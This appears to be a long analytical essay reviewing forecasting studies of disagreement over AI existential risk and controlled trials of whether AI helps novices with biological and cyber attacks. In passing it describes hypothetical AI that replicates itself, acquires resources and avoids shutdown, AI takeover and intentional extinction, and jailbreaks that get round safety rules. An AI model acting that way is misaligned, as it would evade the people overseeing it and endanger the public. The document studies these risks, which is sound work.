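Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. A well-informed person's disagreement is itself evidence, so each side might have been expected to shift a little on learning what the other thought. The lack of movement is less puzzling, they write, if people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when no result is due soon that could embarrass them. A forecaster who is wrong about 2100 will probably never find out. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already pointed to slow feedback as a problem for forecasting tournaments on existential risk.

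Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These participants also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The first finding can be explained without bias. Yudkowsky and Christiano also expected similar events in the near term, despite disagreeing about what would follow. Small differences build up over time. If one person puts the yearly chance of disaster at 0.05% and another at 0.5%, their forecasts for the next two years are about 0.1% and 1%, which both sound low. Over 78 years, the forecasts grow to about 4% and 32%.

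The second finding, that the worried participants misjudged what others believed, is harder to explain by anyone's theory of AI. Perhaps they assumed that everyone thought like their own friends. But this measure favours whichever side is closer to the majority. Most participants gave AI a fairly low chance of causing extinction, so if everyone guessed that the others agreed with them, the sceptics would be nearly right and the worried participants' guesses would be much too high, even though both groups had made the same mistake. This also weakens another of the tournament's results, that the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk.

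If distant deadlines encourage people to seek confirmation, they should affect sceptics too, but both findings are only about the worried side. A more direct test would randomly promise some participants early feedback on a question and see whether this made them more willing to change their minds.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more support. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction during the tournament. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to give more than 10%. Staff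 at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved many of them.

The two groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's view. All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

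The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, which reduced the ratio between the medians, measured in odds, from 333 to 208. The individual forecasts suggest less progress than the medians do. In a group of 11, the median is the sixth-highest answer, and each median moved only because one person changed their forecast. The concerned participant who went from 25% to 20% explained that people had recently taken the risk more seriously than expected, and didn't mention any argument from a sceptic. The sceptic who went from 0.10% to 0.12% had become less certain about where AI development would lead. The sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though their median rose.

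Six of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six cited government or public reactions to AI. Discussion and research also had some effect. One participant went from 65% to 55% after the forum discussions drew attention to ways AI might take over without killing everyone. Another went from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* had been less disastrous for other human species than they had thought. The study had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news but skipped the debate, so the effect of the debate itself is unknown.

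Rosenberg and colleagues examine four hypotheses about why the gap persisted. The sides might not have understood each other, or they might differ in what they expect by 2030, in what they expect in the longer run, or in worldviews that extend beyond AI.

### Understanding without agreement

The first hypothesis came partly from critics of the tournament. Scott Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other topics was not enough time to absorb them.

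The 2023 participants had more time, and most of them could also state the other side's case. When asked for the sceptics' best arguments, concerned participants wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics had given much the same list themselves. The sceptics could also explain why aligning AI with human goals might be difficult and why competition might make companies careless.

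Reciting an opponent's three best points is a fairly weak test of understanding, and some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read a series of essays arguing for concern and could question specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, but the concerned group had no equivalent programme of sceptical arguments. If exposure to arguments mattered most, the sceptics should have moved much further. They didn't, which counts against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the case for AI risk. The project was a weaker test of whether concerned experts would change their minds after long exposure to sceptical arguments.

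Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this first hypothesis "moderate" in one part of their report and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because the study had 22 participants, who put in unequal hours, and no comparison group.

### What a crux is worth

If two people disagree about the distant future because they expect different things to happen soon, they should be able to name an event that will bring their views closer together. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidate cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked these by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to one question to change their forecast on another.

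Let C be the crux, U the final question of whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and P a person's probability. Then:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D measures the distance from an old forecast p to a new one q. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is zero if the forecast doesn't change and rises steeply for large changes.

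In the report's example, a concerned participant gives the catastrophe a 25% probability and the crux a 20% probability. If the crux occurs, the participant's forecast of catastrophe will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the forecast will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts must average to the original 25%, and they do (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). Anyone who expects their future forecast to have a different average should adopt that average now. One sceptic applied this reasoning during the project. This participant saw an even chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, so they concluded that it was already too low and multiplied it by ten.

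For the fall to 6.2%, D is 0.123, and for the rise to 29.7% it is 0.006. The value of information is therefore 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.006, or about 0.029. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.562 for the same person, so the crux has about 5% of that value. The concerned participants' own best questions typically had about this percentage for them, and the figure for the sceptics was nearly 10%.

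These percentages understate the cruxes' strength. The person in the example expects to move by an average of 7.5 percentage points when the crux resolves and 37.5 points after consulting the oracle, so by this simpler measure the crux is worth 20% of an oracle. The logarithmic formula gives a lower figure because it gives extra weight to complete certainty, which only an oracle could provide.

### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

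Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much learning the answer to each question would be expected to reduce the disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant, since an answer can be informative to both without bringing them closer together. The best question by this measure was whether METR, or a similar project, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. It was the most promising crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs.

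The pair with the median result had the aliases Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast at the start | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The alarming result would widen the gap between them to 30.3 points, because Yael would become more worried and Blake would hardly react. The reassuring result would narrow it to 19.2 points, but only because Yael's estimate would fall by 3.5 points. Their combined probability for the alarming result is 22%, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, 1 point less than at the start. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement logarithmically and report a slightly larger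 reduction of 5.35%, or 1.2 points.

Low forecasts also limit how much the sceptics can expect to learn. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ever raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the full 0.1%. Seven years of news also provides limited information about a period of 77 years.

The 5% is an estimate for a single question. Several surprises together might have a far larger effect, but the organisers didn't ask for forecasts that assumed more than one. People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. One candidate crux was whether AI would cause two large disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. Assuming this happened, the concerned group's median forecast was 37% after about ten minutes' thought. After about an hour's thought it was 17%, which meant the group now saw the event as reassuring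 rather than alarming. Concerned participants also often said that new policies would barely affect their forecasts, yet some changed their forecasts substantially during the project because policymakers were paying attention.

The next table gives each group's median answers to some of the other questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they may not average out the way one person's forecasts should.

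| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Concerned forecast of catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptical forecast of catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, an AI writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| The computing power needed for a top result in one field of AI falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
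| World output rises more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% / 19.8% | 0.50% / 0.10% |
| AI solves the Collatz conjecture or an open Hilbert or Millennium Prize problem | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

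The sceptics gave AI a higher chance than the concerned group did of solving one of the mathematical problems in the fourth row. Based on these medians, a solution would make little difference to either group's forecast of catastrophe.

### What the forecasts show about takeoff

Of the project's questions, those in the first two rows come closest to asking about an intelligence explosion. The concerned group thought both events more likely, and both groups treated them as bad signs. But a sceptic who saw AI improving AI without permission would still put the risk at only about 0.2%. The sceptics' lack of concern therefore can't depend entirely on doubting a fast takeoff, because most of it would remain after they saw early signs of one.

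The two groups divided most sharply on the growth question, where the concerned group's answers ran from 15% to 75% and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%. The organisers had chosen participants for their views on extinction, so this gap on economic growth is evidence that the two opinions are correlated. But the sample is a poor guide to how strong the correlation is among experts in general, because recruiting from opposite ends of one question exaggerates the separation on any related question, and the concerned participants came largely from one social network.

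The question's threshold is also low enough that even Christiano's slow takeoff, with growth of about 19% a year, would count as a yes. The sceptics, at 2%, therefore doubted even a slow takeoff by 2070. We can't tell from the concerned group's 43% whether they expected a slow takeoff or a fast one.

Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for safety. Ten of the 22 thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Both groups were divided. Some participants reasoned that such growth requires powerful AI, which is dangerous, while others reasoned that a world with such growth must have kept its AI under control. The question's rules favoured the second view because they excluded anything produced by AI outside human control.

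If both groups knew that the growth would happen, the median probability of catastrophe would be 26% in the concerned group and 0.5% in the sceptical group. The ratio between their odds would be about 70 instead of 333. Agreeing about this kind of growth would remove part of their disagreement about catastrophe, but nearly three quarters of it would remain on a logarithmic scale.

The groups also gave forecasts that may indicate how long they expect takeoff to last. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them said it would never happen. The sceptics therefore seem to expect centuries to pass between AI outperforming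 people at most mental work and AI displacing them in this way. They mentioned important tasks that would still need a person, slow progress in robotics, a shortage of suitable training data, and the possibility that people would choose not to use such systems widely.

This need not mean that sceptics expect a very slow takeoff, since a sceptic might expect AI to become far more capable than people by 2110 but remain under their control for centuries. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow the advice of trustworthy AI systems, or gradually merged with AI. Participants who answered that question differently would give different dates even if they agreed about takeoff.

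### Similar totals, different fears

For the third hypothesis, about the long run, participants estimated the chance of any of several bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The median totals were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, but the two groups differed greatly on timing. The concerned group put 35% on the years before 2100 and almost nothing on those after 2200, whereas the sceptics put 7.6% on the years before 2100 and 20% on 2200 to 3023.

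Nobody has shown that people can forecast centuries ahead, and many participants said their own numbers were speculative. The separate forecasts for outcomes by 2100 show that the similar totals also combine different fears.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
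| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, halves the population without causing extinction | 5% | 1% |
| People use AI to make human life very bad, for example through global surveillance | 2% | 4% |
| AI makes human life very bad without anyone directing it to | 1% | 2.5% |

The concerned group worried mostly about extinction, while the sceptics worried mostly about a miserable world in which people survive. The two groups would probably want different precautions even if they agreed on the total risk.

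The table also separates misuse from misalignment, which the headline forecasts combine. The two groups' medians differed by a factor of 800 for extinction that AI causes intentionally, and by a factor of about 18 for extinction through deliberate human misuse. The sceptics were more worried than the other group about misuse that makes life very bad. The organisers recruited these people because they disagreed about "AI risk", and they disagreed most about misalignment. Predicting their views on misuse from their headline forecasts would overestimate the disagreement and sometimes get its direction wrong.

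Another part of the gap comes from how catastrophe is defined. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median estimate was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. Their odds differed by a factor of about 47, far less than the 333 for existential catastrophe. Several sceptics doubted that AI could reach every last survivor, which has little bearing on whether it could kill billions.

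### Is the rest a difference of worldview?

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups also differ in how they think about the future in general. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes and to distrust long theoretical arguments. The concerned group tended to start from what has happened to other animals since humans arrived, and thought past trends were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI.

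One concerned participant said that sceptics assume humanity will survive unless a series of things goes wrong, while concerned people assume it will perish unless a series of things goes right. The starting assumption can greatly change the estimated risk, even if no single step is given an extreme probability. For example, if extinction requires five independent steps, each with a 25% chance, its probability is about 0.1%. If survival requires five independent successes, each with a 94% chance, the probability of extinction is about 27%. These numbers are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' starting medians.

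That makes a worldview difference plausible, but the project didn't test for one. Participants answered no questions about unrelated subjects, where the same habits of thought should also have divided them. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that if the dispute were only about facts, people would change their minds when they learned a new fact. But they also admit that the discussions supplied little new evidence about what AI will do, so different priors about AI alone would be enough to keep the groups apart. "Worldview" is also a broad label. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about AI debates on a popular podcast, instead sorts the arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Doing the same with these participants' arguments would show which kind of premise divides them most.

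The strongest evidence for a social influence is that, among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether its own side would change its estimate of the risk. If superforecasters as a group came to put the risk at 5% or more, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If leading AI safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. One sceptic explained that if those researchers' reasoning was unconvincing now, their future changes of mind would be too.

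This could be deference, but Rosenberg and colleagues think another explanation is likelier. People who reason alike tend to react alike to new evidence, so a superforecaster who learns that other superforecasters have become worried can infer that they encountered something persuasive. At least one sceptic clearly did defer, doubling a forecast because most other people's were higher and citing the "wisdom of the crowds". Researchers could test the two explanations by telling some participants only that their peers had changed their minds, and giving others the peers' reasons as well. Even the groups' favourite questions were weak in absolute terms, with about 1% of an oracle's value for the median sceptic and 2% for the median concerned participant.

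The project also can't show whether AI experts divide into two groups, because the organisers chose people from opposite ends of the range of opinion. The concerned group's starting median was 25%, far above the 3% chance of extinction given by the tournament's median AI expert. The sceptics' median was 0.1%, below the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Part of the 333-fold difference in odds between the groups therefore comes from recruitment.

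Despite this selection, the gap between the two groups' forecasts was small. The sceptics' forecasts ranged from 0.0000001% (the forecaster later said this was a typo for 0.0001%) to 3%, and the concerned group's from 4% to 65%. Measured by the ratio of their odds, the most worried sceptic was far closer to every concerned participant than to the least worried sceptics. Members of the same group often disagreed about which events would be good or bad signs, and Rosenberg and colleagues write that they seem to have measured many sets of views about AI risk rather than two. By the end of the project, the most worried sceptic forecast 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group forecast 2.4%.

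## Misuse risk: what experts expected and what tests then found

Researchers can test parts of the dispute over misuse, but they can't stage an intelligence explosion to find out who is right about it. In the misuse tests, they give one group AI and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare how well the groups do a task an attacker would need to do. Several teams have run trials like this since 2024. Forecasters made predictions about the result of one trial beforehand, so we can compare what they expected with what happened and with what they believed afterwards.

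### What AI might add

Amodei fears that AI will give would-be attackers the training they lack. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that it already can. They questioned three models from 2024 and judged the answers good enough to guide a motivated user. Many experts think developing biological weapons depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how gained only through practice. Brent and McKelvey think this barrier is overrated, because a model can put much of what the work requires into words.

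Others think AI adds little to what people can already find with search engines and in textbooks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Sara Hooker and colleagues, reviewed the available research and concluded that current models posed no immediate risk, though it also found the studies immature and often speculative. In September 2026, the Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy still thought chatbots had changed biological risk relatively little, according to Enikos, a Greek news site reporting on a New York Times analysis. He expected that models built specifically for biological research could change it more.

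AI might also give attackers a lot of information without making them much more dangerous, if something else holds them back. Olvera's practitioners pointed to the difficulty of the work, and Kapoor and Narayanan pointed to defences such as screening DNA orders. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest kind of biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society shouldn't count on attackers being inexperienced.

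People who agree that AI is dangerous may have different dangers in mind. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a workshop where some participants worried about chatbots that bring more people up to a basic level of skill, and others about specialised tools that extend what skilled people can do. Some trials of planning on paper have included people with doctorates in biology, but the published laboratory trials have tested only beginners. A laboratory trial in which beginners gain nothing is therefore weak evidence about specialists.

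### Openly released models and "marginal risk"

The claim that AI adds little can be stated more precisely in terms of marginal risk, the extra danger a model creates beyond what people could do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Narayanan was also a co-author, so he and Kapoor held this part of their position before they wrote about AI as a normal technology.

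*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. An analyst first defines the threat precisely, then assesses how large the risk is and how good the defences are without open models. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of how much risk releasing the model would add and asks how hard it would be to defend against that added risk. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

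Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research could not establish the marginal risk for biological weapons or cyberattacks. This is a weaker claim than saying the risk is low, although they did think it was low in some cases. They also suggested that people disagreed partly because earlier studies covered different steps and made different assumptions. For example, one study might show that a model gives dangerous answers and another that a search engine gives them too, leaving readers of each with opposite impressions.

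*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the approach but objects that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm will follow, because people can train a downloaded model further and remove its safety protections. It therefore recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new comparison.

An analyst who compares each new model only with its predecessor will miss the cumulative increase in risk. If each of ten releases multiplies an attacker's chance of success by 1.1, each increase looks minor, but together they multiply the chance by 2.6. Most of the trials avoid this problem by using a control group without AI as the baseline.

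### The virology test that AI passed early

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, then estimated it again assuming AI had reached various abilities. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. The generalists' answers were similar, although the two kinds of forecaster had disagreed far more about extinction from AI.

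The median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, according to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. But the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The forecasts show how surprising this should have been. A forecaster's overall risk estimate should equal the average of their estimates with and without an event, weighted by how likely they think the event is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test can therefore give AI at most a 20% chance of passing (0.3 ÷ 1.5), even if they think the risk would otherwise be zero. On learning that AI had passed the test, which the question assumed would take place in early 2026, this person should have raised their estimate about fivefold.

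The institute's next survey on the subject found no such rise. Some months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people, which should, if anything, have raised the estimate.

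The two surveys had different samples, so this does not show that any particular expert ignored their own forecast. Some people in the second sample may not have heard about o3. After AI passed the test, others may have decided that it measured less than they had thought. People's quick answers about hypothetical events can also be a poor guide to how they will react, as the 2023 debate between sceptics and concerned experts showed.

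They might also have expected safeguards to cancel the extra risk. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The median expert therefore agreed with Amodei that AI could add serious danger and with Kapoor and Narayanan that defences could contain it. But Enikos reports that scientists and AI executives were still calling for tighter controls on synthetic DNA in June 2026. Forecasters who relied on this safeguard were therefore assuming controls that were not yet fully in place.

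One version of the safeguards also required that the weights of the most advanced models stay closed. The experts judged this requirement together with the other measures, so we can't tell how much danger they attributed to open release.

### Trials on paper and on screens

The first well-known trials tested how well people could plan biological attacks. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 small teams play attackers. Four teams had only the internet, and 11 also had one of two AI models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and eight specialists then scored its plan for biological and operational feasibility on scales from 1 to 9. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two, so that strength in one area could not hide a fatal weakness in the other. A plan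 that scored 9 and 1 would get 3, instead of the 5 that an ordinary average would give.

Mouton and colleagues found that access to AI made no statistically significant difference, but warned that the teams' differing skills probably mattered much more than whether they had AI. With four teams in the control group, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The result was reasonable evidence against dramatic uplift in 2023, but it did little to rule out a modest uplift.

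OpenAI ran its own study, in which people worked alone to find information, and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024) reports that critics said the study understated the danger, because it used a statistical correction that made it harder for a result to count as significant. Walsh thought that even "mild uplift" might overstate the danger, since looking up information is a long way from producing a weapon.

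Two years later, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI helped beginners a great deal on some computer-based tasks. The study gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because they had ample time and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice's help. About 90% of participants said the models' safeguards had caused them little difficulty.

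Amazon researchers and outside weapons specialists then ran a much larger planning trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 527 people with a little relevant training. One group planned with an unreleased Amazon model, a second planned without it, and a third started without it and then used it. Specialists scored all the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

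The team decided in advance what would count as uplift. Some part of the plans had to improve by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who used AI from the start and for those who added it later. Radiological plans met this standard, but biological, chemical and nuclear ones did not. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when the team retested it.

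In chemistry, specialists rated the AI's instructions as expert-level in 69% of cases, yet the plans did not improve enough to meet the trial's standard, which required two separate improvements. An AI can therefore be very knowledgeable without making its users much more dangerous than a search engine would, as the marginal-risk argument holds. But the trial could have missed a real benefit that appeared in only one comparison.

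### What happened in the laboratory

Active Site's trial is the best evidence on whether novices can turn AI's advice into laboratory work. Before the trial, GovAI, an AI policy institute, had published *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which estimated what such a trial could imply. The paper calculated that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI increased the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and if a separate study of attack planning found a significant effect. The higher risk would amount to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. Its author, Luca Righetti, later helped run the Active Site trial.

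*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports completion rates of 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without. With groups of 77 and 76 people, a standard 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7. The trial is therefore good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not produce a 10-point gain within eight weeks. The workflow only modelled how a virus is made, so it tested GovAI's first condition indirectly, but the result did not support the higher estimate.

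AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 recorded steps, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. Sceptics and worried readers can therefore both cite the study accurately, because AI made no significant difference to the main result but the group with AI was ahead at almost every step.

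Over six weeks, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

These results need not conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, because answering a question on a screen involves no manual work. The quality of the advice also differed. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right materials, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Brent and McKelvey had found the advice of older models accurate. Their conversations may have gone better than the novices' because someone who already knows the subject can ask better questions and notice a bad answer.

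### How forecasters reacted

One of the people who ran the trial wrote for METR (2026) that its result surprised many experts. Forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected beforehand show how far the result was from what experts expected.

| Median forecast of completion rate | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
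| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the largest errors, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference from the other groups could be chance. Much of their error was unrelated to AI, since they expected nearly a third of novices to succeed with only the internet. Long laboratory experience is one reason to trust Olvera's practitioners about how hard the work is, but it may also make people forget how hard it was to learn.

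Experts therefore erred in both directions within about a year. They expected AI to match virologists on the virology test more than five years later than it did, and then expected it to help novices in a laboratory much more than it did. A general tendency to either overestimate or underestimate AI would not explain both mistakes.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result and gave new estimates of outbreak risk. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs, although Parry and colleagues write that most revised slightly downwards.

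The forecasters' answers about a possible 2026 repeat of the trial suggest how far they should have revised their risk estimates. The median estimate would be 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, but 0.3% if only 5% succeeded with AI. A fivefold difference in success with AI therefore corresponded to a little more than a twofold difference in estimated risk. The actual result was about a fifth of what the median forecaster had expected, and the estimated risk fell by a third, somewhat less than their answers implied.

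The forecasts also drew closer together. The middle half spanned a 200-fold range in the first survey, from 0.005% to 1%, and a much narrower range in the second. Forecasters with different views may have converged because they saw the same evidence, but they had also seen one another's estimates by then, so some may have moved towards the group.

Writers on each side mostly kept their positions. The result fit what the sceptics had said, so it gave them no reason to change their minds. Among the worried, SecureBio's staff disputed the reason for the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that a 2026 model recommended the right materials where its mid-2025 predecessor had recommended the wrong ones, and Jia and colleagues argued that inexperience is a weak barrier anyway. An explanation offered after a disappointing result deserves some suspicion, but this one can be tested. If bad advice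 was the main obstacle, novices with current models should now do clearly better than those without. The forecasters disagree, and their median prediction for a 2026 repeat was that 7% would succeed with AI, rising to 11% by 2030.

SecureBio also helped test o3 against the virologists and run the study by Zhang and colleagues. Its staff may return to the subject because they know it best, but the evidence for concern comes from fewer independent groups than the number of publications suggests.

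### Did RAND change its mind?

RAND's publications on biological risk have expressed growing concern about AI. In January 2024, Mouton and colleagues concluded that AI could not yet usefully help plan a biological attack, and that its troubling answers mostly repeated what was already on the internet. Brent and McKelvey posted the first version of a contrary argument in June 2025, and RAND published it that December. In June 2026, Lee, Worland and colleagues found in another RAND report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, that AI agents could begin to operate specialised biological software, which might lower the expertise its users need. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, said that the opportunity to build preventive measures "is open now", according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

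This is less of a reversal than it looks. Mouton and colleagues compared people with and without AI, using models from 2023, while Brent and McKelvey examined the responses of 2024 models and had no control group. Mouton and colleagues had also said that they did not measure how far AI was from becoming useful to an attacker, and recommended watching for changes. Both findings could be right if a model gives accurate guidance that a capable team could have found without it.

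The reports also have no authors in common. An organisation's published conclusions can change without anyone there changing their mind, because it hires or publishes different people. To learn whether evidence changed the minds of RAND's researchers, someone would have to ask Mouton, Lucas and Guest what they think now.

### Cyberattacks

RAND also ran the main controlled trial of cyber misuse, for the UK's AI Security Institute, and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them with access to AI, tried to complete three simulated attacks. Most of the results were not statistically significant, and hardly anybody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

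On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the first questions, so AI may have helped them mainly to get started and keep going. That would matter to anyone who thinks, as Amodei does about biology, that the danger depends on how many people are able to try.

In the cyber trial, half of the participants with AI encountered refusals. The trial therefore tested AI roughly as the public gets it, but Active Site used models without their biological safety filters. Guardrails could partly explain the weak cyber result, but not the biological one.

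Participants in the trial RAND published in May 2026 used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models had overtaken by then. Anthropic had withheld its more powerful Mythos model from general release, and the model's hacking abilities caused alarm. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a growing belief among AI executives and biosecurity experts that biology will be the next field to need protection. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a co-author of the study by Zhang and colleagues, expected biology's own "Mythos moment" within a year and thought a large biological attack was possible in that time. Hausenloy gave no probabilities, but the next year or so will test these expectations.

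There is also growing evidence from real attackers. The Irish Times reports on University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, including for work on explosives. The militants' work on explosives fits Olvera's argument that AI gives attackers no particular reason to switch to biological weapons.

In cyber as in biology, models score impressively when experts test them, but novices gain much less in a controlled trial. If the gap in biology exists because lab work takes manual skill, the gap in cyberattacks should close sooner, because a hacker can work entirely on a computer.

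### LEAP's ninth wave

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts about AI harms between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress until 2030. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers.

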